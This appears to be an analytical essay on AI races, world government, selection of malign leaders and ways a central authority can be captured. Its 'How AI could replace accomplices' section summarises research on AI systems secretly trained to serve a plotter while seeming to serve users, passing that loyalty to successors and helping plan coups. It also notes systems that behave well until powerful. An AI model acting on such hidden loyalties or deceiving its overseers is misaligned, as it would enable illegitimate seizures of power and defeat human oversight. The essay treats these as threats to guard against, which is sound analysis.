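A world authority could make every state do its share to limit dangerous emissions, and this would require far less intrusive powers than stopping lone plotters. Emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few go unpunished.

Bostrom cites the Cold War as historical evidence. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and he estimates that eliminating most of the weapons would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, which he blames on the lack of an authority able to enforce a treaty. He also warns against waiting until a new danger is obvious, because negotiations can take decades and states that agreed early may change their minds before the last one is ready to sign.

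The same history can support the opposite conclusion, because the superpowers changed their incentives without a central authority. They made their race less dangerous by building forces that took away most of the advantage of striking first. They were lucky that the oceans hide submarines well, and a future technology may offer no such hiding place.

### Three ways to stop competition

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, tries to list everything that could prevent an "evolutionary" future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be a disaster. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers died, moved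 away or took up farming. Nobody had decided that humanity should live this way, or could have with Stone Age technology.

Assadi finds three conditions that could in principle prevent such a future:

- a world government bans practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want;
- strong multilateral coordination lets independent states hold one another back;
- a strong defensive advantage makes each community so hard to conquer that it can ignore what its competitors do.

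Assadi finds it hard to see what else would stop competition from determining the outcome for everyone if world government, multilateral coordination and defensive advantage all fail to come about. Anyone who agrees can work out a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Suppose a reader gives world government a 30 per cent chance, multilateral coordination 40 per cent if there is no world government, and defensive advantage 20 per cent if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures, but he argues that a person needs to be very sure of at least one of the three conditions before dismissing the danger.

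Assadi thinks a world government would make it possible to choose the future deliberately, but would not guarantee it. Such a government might not last, and even a million years of unity would be a small part of the time for which the Earth can support life. He also leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be. People might live well in one, and it need not involve a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

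Assadi's best evidence for multilateral coordination is on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along by one spot a day, so everybody got a turn at the good places. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Among states, Assadi points to the successful campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Both cases are encouraging but fairly easy. A fisher who cheated might catch more fish, but would not gain the power to dominate the others.

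Agreements between military rivals face two further obstacles. No court can hold a sovereign state to its promises, and secrecy makes it hard for rivals to agree on how likely each is to win a war. If they did agree, they could in principle settle on terms that reflected those odds instead of fighting. But the United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without making them easier to attack. Assadi hopes that new technology will help, such as cryptographic methods that prove a single fact and reveal nothing else.

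This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, in whose model more knowledge always makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance, but the teams in that model cannot bargain. Knowing who is ahead gives rivals reasons to hurry when they can only compete, whereas rivals who can make a deal need to know enough to trust it. Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of agreements. A sensible treaty would therefore let inspectors check how careful each side was, while limiting what the rivals learned about how close each was to winning. That may be hard in practice, since anyone who inspects an AI system's safety will probably learn something about what it can do.

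### Whether a merger removes the race

Some proposals to centralise AI would merge only some of the competitors. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether Western countries should bring their AGI development into a single project. This would end the race between Western companies, but they expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race one another. A government could also reduce racing between separate companies by regulating them well, so a merger should be compared with regulated competition as well as with a free-for-all.

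The worry about internal teams calls into question the mathematical model's assumption that a merged team has one set of interests. Two laboratories that move into the same building but keep competing for computing power and promotion have not merged in the model's sense. Unlike rival companies, though, they have a common superior who can order both to stop.

Competition can also make companies safer, because it gives them reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. Armstrong and his co-authors don't account for this, because in their model safety only slows a team down. Forethought is unsure how much competition would help with AGI, and adds that customers have to be able to tell which systems are safer. Customers soon notice a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they would struggle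 to detect a system that behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled all the West's computing power, it might pull further ahead, and with a longer lead it could afford to slow down later. Faster development now could therefore mean a more careful finish. But several things might cancel this out:

- China might centralise its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently.
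- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas.
- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- The project's secrets would probably be harder to steal, but China would try harder to steal them.
- If the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause.

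The last of these is especially awkward because the best time to pause would be after AI becomes about as capable as people but before it becomes superintelligent. Safety work is most valuable then, but the rival is presumably also close to finishing.

In the race model, such a merger could leave the risk unchanged. Suppose that six companies with an enmity of one third merge into two national projects with full enmity. The product en, enmity multiplied by the number of competitors, is 2 before and after, so at µ = 1 the risk stays at 50 per cent. If the companies' enmity had been below one third, the merger would have increased the risk. These figures are invented, but company directors competing for customers can plausibly accept defeat more easily than governments that fear for their independence.

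Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad overall, but its tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. No Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would be closely tied to the American government. All this would make a coup, and even a permanent dictatorship, more likely. The project's founders could write in checks and balances, but a very powerful project might be able to ignore its own rules, whereas a company cannot end competition by changing its policies.

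Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge several ways they could be wrong. Regulation of several companies might fail, perhaps because governments have so little experience with catastrophic risks from AI. Only a single project might be able to protect its secrets. China might lack the computing power to respond, in which case centralisation would lengthen the American lead. Their judgement also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of doom from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept their whole analysis and still want the merger.

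Their verdict does not directly apply to a world authority. Much of their case against a single Western project rests on how China would respond, and a project that included China would not have that problem. But it would also have no outside rival, so their fears about concentrated power would apply more strongly. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than whether there is one project or several.

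### What players did in 43 simulated races

A real AI race cannot be run several times to see how it goes, but people can simulate one in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The teams aim to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

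When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement. The facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy its AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team accepted.

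This last result is striking because the players cared about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The pressure of the race apparently led many of them to act against their beliefs. But a player who delays on the last turn of a game gains nothing, while a real company that delays a product can release it the next year. Some players did pause earlier, before AI became so powerful, and those games often went better.

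The games are weak evidence about the real world. Three facilitators designed and ran the game, interpreted the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Some of the racing was built in, because they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The broken agreements were also partly a result of the rules, since facilitators could privately ask each team whether it wished to keep its word. The games do show that well-informed people can race towards an outcome they fear when the rules reward it, much as the equations predict.

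The findings of Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not clearly favour centralisation. They found that coordination went best when governments took over their companies, particularly if the governments also had an agreement with each other, though deception could still wreck it. That supports central control within each country. Between countries, they came to think that a good outcome often required a guarantee that each side could keep its own form of government, whoever won the race. Without that guarantee, the side that was behind had reason to see the leader's success as a threat to its existence, and sometimes started a war to prevent it.

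## What competition for power implies about the intentions of the powerful

Players who attacked the leading side in those games feared what it would do once it had won. That fear is well founded if contests for great power tend to go to people who abuse it. But it can also arise among contenders who all mean well, because none of them can be sure of the others' intentions, so even a government made up entirely of decent people could give every rival a reason to arm. The claim that people who abuse power tend to win it therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that rivals must guard against whoever wins.

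### Who wins a contest for power

Adverse selection occurs when a position attracts or rewards the people least suited to be trusted with it. It is the first objection to world government in *Gaming the future*, which argues that the bigger the prize, the less likely it is that all the contenders mean well. The problem extends beyond the leader because, as the Foresight Institute points out, a world authority would consist of individuals, and it could give the malicious ones far more reach than they would have had alone.

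The more people compete for power, the more likely it is that at least one of them is malign. If 1 per cent of contenders are malign, a group of ten has about a 90 per cent chance of including none, while a group of 200 has only a 13 per cent chance. But only one contender wins, and if malign people have no advantage, the chance that the winner is malign is 1 per cent in both groups. A bigger contest raises that chance only if it attracts a larger share of malign contenders or gives them an advantage.

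A simple formula separates these two effects. Suppose that a share m of the contenders is malign, and that each of them is k times as likely to win as a benign one. Then

chance of a malign winner = mk / (mk + 1 − m).

Competition for power works like a raffle. Of 100 contenders, 99 are benign and hold one ticket each, and one is malign and holds k tickets. If k is 10, the malign contender holds 10 of 109 tickets and wins about 9 per cent of the time. If k is 100, it holds 100 of 199 and wins about half the time.

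| Malign share of contenders (m) | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured m or k for high office, and real people do not divide neatly into benign and malign.

There are reasons to expect k to rise with the prize. People who seek office to get something done usually limit how hard they try and what they will do to win, while someone who wants power for its own sake wants an office more the more power it carries. Bribing an official or framing an opponent is also worth the risk only if the prize is large enough. But a decent person would also fight much harder to stop a tyrant from taking over the world than to win a seat on the town council. How far k rises therefore depends a good deal on whether dirty methods work.

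Small advantages can also compound, because most leaders reach the top through a series of promotions. If malign people are 1.2 times as likely as others to win each of ten promotions, k is about 6 by the end. If they are twice as likely, k is over 1,000.

An authority that lasts will also have many leaders. With a new contest every five years, the chance of at least one malign leader in a century is 18 per cent if each contest has a 1 per cent risk of producing one, and 85 per cent if the risk is the 9 per cent from the table. One malign leader in twenty need not be a disaster if other institutions can remove them, but the leader of a world authority would be unusually well placed to prevent their own removal.

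Choosing leaders by lottery would bring k down to 1, because campaigning couldn't affect the result. Getting k below 1 requires someone who can recognise malign contenders and has the power to reject them. Voters with a free press can sometimes do this, as can colleagues who have watched a candidate for years. Dividing the office's powers also helps, by making the office less worth competing for.

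### Dishonest students in Bangalore and Copenhagen

Two similar experiments on who wants to work for the government came to opposite results. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning from half a rupee for a 1 to three rupees for a 6. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but the median total was 164, when honest reports would have given 147. About a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach about once in a hundred tries. Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job.

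To test whether lying about dice is related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had checked the nurses' attendance in surprise visits over two years. Nurses who reported more points than the median were 7.1 per cent more likely to be absent fraudulently, which is unusually good evidence that behaviour in a laboratory game is related to behaviour at work. But the nurses cheated much less than the students, which one would not expect if dishonest people filled the public service. This comparison is imperfect because the nurses played at work, and for sweets instead of money.

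In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) found the reverse in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. Their participants were 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Graduates in these and closely related fields fill most administrative posts in central government. The students had to guess 40 rolls of a die, but reported each guess only after seeing the result. An honest player would have about a 12 per cent chance of guessing ten or more correctly, yet 73 per cent of the students claimed that many. Those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated an estimated 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

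The difference makes sense if dishonest people go wherever dishonesty or ambition earns them the most. In Hanna and Wang's simple model, a person prefers a government job if its salary and other benefits, such as bribes or the satisfaction of serving the public, are worth more than a private wage. In Denmark bribes are rare and public jobs pay less than private ones, so students who care mostly about money prefer private jobs. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical wages, and higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students.

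These experiments are about m, the kind of people who enter the contest, and provide little evidence about k. They measured petty cheating and the career plans of students, which are very different from a bid for supreme power. Wang cautioned, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), that the Indian results do not necessarily apply elsewhere. Still, the experiments are evidence against any general law that public office attracts bad people. Whether it does seems to depend on what they can gain from holding it.

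Denmark's example is not very reassuring about a world authority, where a dishonest official could gain a great deal. Denmark also has prosecutors who go after corrupt officials, and a scandal over gifts from the IT company Atea led to more than ten convictions. A world authority would need prosecutors who could act against its own leaders, and no outside state could step in if they failed.

Other studies test more directly what happens when political office becomes more valuable. In Brazil, federal payments to municipalities jump at fixed population thresholds, so towns just above and just below a threshold are similar except in how much money the mayor controls. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) found that larger payments increased corruption and lowered the average education of candidates for mayor.

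The European Parliament provided a similar test when a new law equalised its members' salaries, which had differed by up to a factor of ten. Fisman, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Labor Supply of Politicians*, found that higher pay made members more likely to stand again but lowered the quality of those elected, judged by how selective their universities were. In a 2012 version, Fisman and colleagues estimated that doubling a member's salary raised the probability of standing again by 23 percentage points. According to Chicago Booth's *If You Want Better Politicians, Pay Them Less*, the raise mattered most to weaker members, who had worse job prospects outside politics.

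Both results fit the claim that a bigger prize attracts worse contenders. But a degree from an ordinary university does not indicate bad intentions, and some of the worst people in history were highly able. Hanna and Wang found no evidence that selecting students by ability would make the public service more or less honest.

### Psychopaths in office

People with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders, but the correlation is weak. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined data from 92 samples, measuring boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy at levels too low for a clinical diagnosis. It concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". Newspapers often report that many chief executives are psychopaths, but Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of executive suites full of them.

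The link between psychopathy and becoming a leader appeared in men but hardly at all in women. Landay and Harms write in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that organisations are failing entirely to screen out dangerous men. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis that linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. Perhaps bosses are easier to charm than colleagues. If so, a world authority whose senior officials chose their own successors would be at more risk of promoting psychopathic people than one that also consulted those who had worked under the candidates.

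A weak correlation could still matter if it recurs at every promotion. It could also weaken at higher levels. Landay and colleagues found signs that the relationship is curved, which suggests that moderate tendencies may help a career more than extreme ones. The research isn't good enough to settle this. According to the review *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, most studies of such traits at work rely on one-time surveys in which people describe themselves, and many results conflict.

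Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on a very small number of people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao rather than on the average manager. By "malevolent" they mean people who are very high in at least some of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think such people may be overrepresented among political and military leaders, because they crave power and are willing to do what it takes to get it. A malevolent leader with control over advanced AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs and to carry out threats, and might rule permanently.

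They acknowledge that this is uncertain. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good, and extremist ideology or political instability may explain more than personality does. Autocracies have also produced rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, whom they consider relatively beneficial. But a large meta-analysis could easily miss the people they fear, because much of what psychologists know about psychopaths comes from prisoners, whereas the most dangerous people control their impulses, avoid a diagnosis and pretend to be selfless.

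This makes it hard to get k below 1 by screening candidates. A clever candidate can lie in an interview or a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that nobody can manipulate. Hanna and Wang's results suggest that indirect tests work better: nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery did not predict their absences, but cheating in the dice game did. However, if the dice game were used to choose a world president, it would soon stop being useful because candidates would learn to game it.

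Ruthlessness in leaders does not always harm the public. According to *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders*, more Machiavellian American presidents received better performance ratings and had more success with legislation. But Congress and the courts could still stop these presidents, who also had to leave office when their terms ended.

All of this evidence comes from people competing for limited power under somebody else's supervision, so we can't use it to estimate k for a world authority. Adverse selection also affects existing states. Suppose that k is 10 in each of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and that 1 per cent of contenders are malign. The chance that at least one of the nine leaders is malign is 58 per cent, slightly higher than the 50 per cent for a single authority with k at 100. Anyone who fears that one bad leader could start a nuclear war might therefore prefer the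 single authority even if its k is ten times higher, although a malign leader among nine would still have to take the other eight into account.

Rivalry can also select among whole societies, and Assadi points out that this may change what the competitors value. For example, if space colonists who use their resources only to make more colonists spread fastest, they may eventually crowd out everybody who cares about anything else. A world government could end such competition, but if it were founded after a long period of it, its founders would already have the values that competition had favoured. This is a reason to centralise early, if at all, but it is equally sensible to want to wait until people know how to choose good rulers.

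### Why peaceful states fear each other

Even if every leader were benign, none could be certain that the others were. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the resulting problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind, and everybody may end up worse off.

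Suppose two governments each think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor. Arming costs 5 units, and meeting an aggressor unarmed means losing 100. Staying unarmed therefore carries an expected loss of 10 units, so both governments arm. If their estimates are right, there is an 81 per cent chance that both were peaceful and wasted their money. Neither should infer anything from the other's decision to arm, since a peaceful state would have armed too. But governments find it hard to believe that anyone could be afraid of them, as Jervis observed, so they tend to take a rival's weapons as proof of hostility.

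Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look like offensive ones. Advanced AI may well meet the second condition, because a system that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. The Foresight Institute gives the example of nuclear weapons, which large governments hurried to develop because they felt threatened and thought the weapons would make them safer.

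Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security and power, are more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, and that this is one reason even states that only want to survive try to become as powerful as they can. Even if a government could prove its good intentions today, it could not guarantee the intentions of the next government.

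Andrew Kydd replies in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can reveal their intentions through costly signals, which are concessions that a trustworthy state would make but an untrustworthy one usually would not. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If every trustworthy state would make a certain concession, and only one in ten untrustworthy states would, then seeing it raises the observer's confidence that the rival is trustworthy from 50 to 91 per cent. A speech about peace leaves it at 50, because either kind of state can make one. Kydd's main example of successful signalling is the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did, announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops, and then let the communist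 governments of Eastern Europe fall. These concessions persuaded Western leaders who had distrusted his words to trust him.

Both sides in the argument over world government can use the realist premise that intentions are unknowable. Supporters can argue that even well-meaning rivals will therefore go on threatening each other, and that the only lasting cure is to abolish the rivalry. Opponents can reply that nobody can know the intentions of the people who propose to abolish it either. I think the opponents have the stronger argument, because a state that misjudges a rival still has its own army, while people who misjudge a world ruler may have nothing left to resist with.

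Costly signals are also less help here than they were in the Cold War. A malign leader who only wants a border province will not give up half his army to look peaceful, but one who expects to rule the world might give up almost anything, as long as he gets it back at the end. The bigger the prize, the more a benign contender has to sacrifice before anyone can distinguish him from a malign one. George Washington sent about as good a signal as a politician can when he resigned his command in 1783 and went home to his farm. His resignation helped make Americans willing to trust him with the presidency six years later, but it was no evidence about the presidents who would come after him.

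### "Someone worse will build it"

Developers of dangerous technology often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, someone worse would develop it first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. The same reasoning could justify a bid for world power.

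It has some force because scruples can make the selection problem worse. If 100 contenders include one malign person, and 90 of the benign ones withdraw on principle, the malign share rises from 1 to 10 per cent. With k at 10, the chance of a malign winner rises from 9 to 53 per cent.

But the argument assumes that the worse contender would succeed anyway. Suppose that a careless rival's version of a technology has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful developer's version only 20 per cent. Suppose also that if the careful developer enters, one of the two is certain to build the technology, and the careful developer does so first 60 per cent of the time. The total risk is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 32 per cent. That is lower than the 50 per cent risk of staying out if the rival was certain to succeed alone, but higher than the 20 per cent risk if the rival had only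 a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. On these numbers, the careful developer should enter only if the rival's chance of succeeding alone is above 64 per cent. Racing may also make both developers less careful, which would raise that threshold.

People are bad at estimating the chance that a rival will get a weapon first. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed.

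The argument can also increase the number of competitors. OpenAI was supposed to be a better alternative to Google. Some of its staff wanted more emphasis on safety and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023 after promising a third option beside Google and OpenAI. Each founder may have been sincere, and one of them may have been right about the others. But in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely.

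Governments make this argument about each other. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it makes caution look like surrender and might start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American claims about a race with China to build superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China's government was trying to win one. This correction is important, but it doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly aim to build AGI, and a government can change its plans much faster than outsiders can find out. If American policy did persuade Beijing to race, the American claims would become true even though they were unjustified when they were made.

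Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race to build it would then be extremely dangerous for the racers. Rivals might attack to prevent a defeat, and the winner might lose control of the system. Two governments that understood this would both prefer mutual restraint, and would race only because they did not trust each other, a problem that costly signals can solve. But a government that expected to control its superintelligence and to finish before anyone attacked would still prefer to race, and so would one that suspected its rival of thinking this way.

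## How a central authority can be captured

The Foresight Institute argues that even if decent people win the contest for supreme power, they will become a target for everyone who wants to use their powers for other ends. Its example is Google, whose employees believed in the motto "Don't be evil" but still gathered a dangerous amount of personal information in one place. Attempts to encrypt the messages stored in Gmail never succeeded. Without having to corrupt the people in charge, a foreign state hacked the company and the American government demanded customers' data through national security letters, which need no judge's approval.

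A world authority's powers would be far more tempting to seize or steal than a store of emails. Its own leaders or guards might seize them, an interest group or member state might gradually gain control of the authority, or outsiders might steal its tools. Any of this could happen even if nobody threatened its officials.

### Seizure by leaders or guards

Insiders already have most of what they need to seize an authority, since they command people who are used to obeying them. But they can't be sure that enough of those people will help them break the law. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore hurry to take over broadcasting stations to make their victory look certain. If the coup succeeds, they gain control of the whole authority at once, including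 the police who would have arrested them.

The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They held President Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. But officers of the KGB's own Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

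Even if subordinates go along with a seizure of power, an outside force may still intervene. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. About nine weeks later Septimius Severus, who commanded an army on the Danube, marched on Rome, seized the throne for himself and dismissed the guard. He could do this because the guard didn't control his army. If a world authority had a monopoly of force, no outside army could remove whoever captured it.

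### How AI could replace accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for willing subordinates. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the country. If machines can do that work, people can no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part.

Suppose each person a plotter relies on has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or informing the police. The chance that everyone goes along with the plot is then about 8 per cent if it needs 50 people, and 77 per cent if it needs five.

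Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways in which a few people could gain this kind of control. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps claiming that an emergency requires it. Somebody at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him while they appeared to serve their users. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so they might pass this loyalty on. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons. The plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army first, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

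This argument is about future systems, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Robots would have to become much better at holding buildings and streets before they could replace soldiers. AI might instead make coups harder. The three authors want developers to train systems to refuse to help with a coup, and a system that always refused would be more reliable than the Alpha unit, whose officers might have decided differently on another day.

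The ability to refuse corrupt orders has to be built into AI systems before they are in use. The Foresight Institute expects governments to deploy automated enforcement without it first, because a machine that questions corrupt orders takes longer to develop than one that obeys them. Somebody independent also has to check that the systems would really refuse. Forethought argues that a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single AI project than in one of several, which is one reason it tentatively opposes merging the Western projects.

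### Gradual control from outside

An interest group or a member state can legally gain influence over a central authority. It needs money, expertise or votes that the authority depends on, and the patience to keep asking for favours. It usually influences particular decisions rather than controlling the whole authority, but those decisions still benefit from the authority's good reputation.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups are often better than the general public at influencing an authority. Suppose a rule costs each of the world's eight billion people a dollar a year and brings ten companies $800 million each. Each company has reason to spend millions on keeping the rule, while nobody else has reason to spend more than a dollar on opposing it. Rival companies, journalists and honest staff can hinder capture. Member states can also do so by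 withholding their money or leaving, but nobody could leave a singleton, a single authority that governs the whole world.

The World Bank had a small scandal of this kind over its annual *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their positions. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, raising its rank in that edition from 85th to 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, and at the time of the changes the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role.

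If the investigators were right, managers who wanted China's support raised its ranking by seven places, even though China didn't control the Bank. The Bank eventually corrected itself. Its staff reported irregularities in 2020, more than two years after the edition came out, and the Bank suspended the report, published WilmerHale's findings and then abolished the ranking. Abolishing it did fairly little harm because investors could manage without *Doing Business*, but a world authority that found the same fault in its weapons inspections couldn't simply stop inspecting.

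Governments have also misused Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces exchange information. At a member's request, Interpol can issue a red notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political matters, but some governments have obtained notices against dissidents by accusing them of ordinary crimes. This lets a government reach opponents who have fled abroad without controlling Interpol, as long as the accusation is plausible and the reviewer misses the real motive.

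In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain who had refugee status in Australia, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's policy didn't allow a notice against a refugee at the request of the country he had fled. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand kept him in prison until February 2019, when Bahrain dropped its extradition request after an international campaign.

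Interpol has only partly corrected the problem. It now has a team that checks requests for red notices before it issues them, and a commission that can order it to delete a notice afterwards. But it handles thousands of requests a year and relies on its members to tell the truth about them. Al-Araibi also benefited because Interpol can't order an arrest or an extradition, which left Australia able to argue with Thailand about what should happen to him. A world police force with its own officers might have quickly handed him over.

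The Nazis captured Interpol's predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The commission was based in Vienna and the head of the Vienna police was its president, so the Nazis gained control of it along with the city's police. Reinhard Heydrich, a leading organiser of the Holocaust, became its president in 1940, and its offices and files later moved to Berlin. The commission had no means of freeing itself. Police from other countries rebuilt it in 1946, after their governments had defeated Germany.

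### Theft of secrets and tools

A thief needs only one insider or one way into a computer network, which is much less than any of these captors needs. Guards, background checks and access rules can stop many thieves, but once a design or a piece of software has been stolen, its owner can't get it back.

The Manhattan Project had fences, censors and army counterintelligence officers, but at least four Soviet spies worked at its Los Alamos laboratory. The physicist Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Theodore Hall, another physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence himself in November 1944. His information on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes, was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm it, according to the US energy department's history site, OSTI. A government that suspects one spy of spreading false information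 can check his reports against those of another, so independent spies are more useful together than separately.

Stealing nuclear secrets helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner and more cheaply, as the Nuclear Museum notes. It still had to build the factories and produce the plutonium, which took until 1949. Stealing instructions for a weapon that could be made without factories would have been far more dangerous.

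The American government was slow to discover the spies and couldn't always punish them. It learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and a trial would have exposed Venona, the secret American project that decoded Soviet messages. The FBI identified Oscar Seborer, an army technician, in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union. Until 1995, the public knew of only two Los Alamos spies (Klehr and Haynes, 2019, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*). Seborer's name became public in 2019. An authority that estimated its risk of theft by counting known thefts would probably get too low a figure.

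In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had lost. Within weeks, other hackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A world authority able to disable any laboratory or weapon would have similar tools, and could lose them too.

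### Why theft and seizure differ

Dividing the work among several projects, rather than giving it all to one central authority, makes theft more likely because a thief can copy the technology from any one of them. It also makes a complete seizure less likely, because a captor would have to take over every project to deprive everyone else of the technology.

Suppose three AI projects hold the same dangerous secret, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing it to a thief. One theft is enough to let the secret out, so the combined risk is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. A single project is safer if its risk is below that, even if it guards the secret less well than each of the three did.

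Suppose each of three independent projects has a 10 per cent chance of falling to a coup. The chance that at least one falls is 27 per cent, but in most of those cases the other two remain to oppose the captor. Someone who had to take all three by separate coups would have a one in a thousand chance of success, compared with one in ten if there were only a single project.

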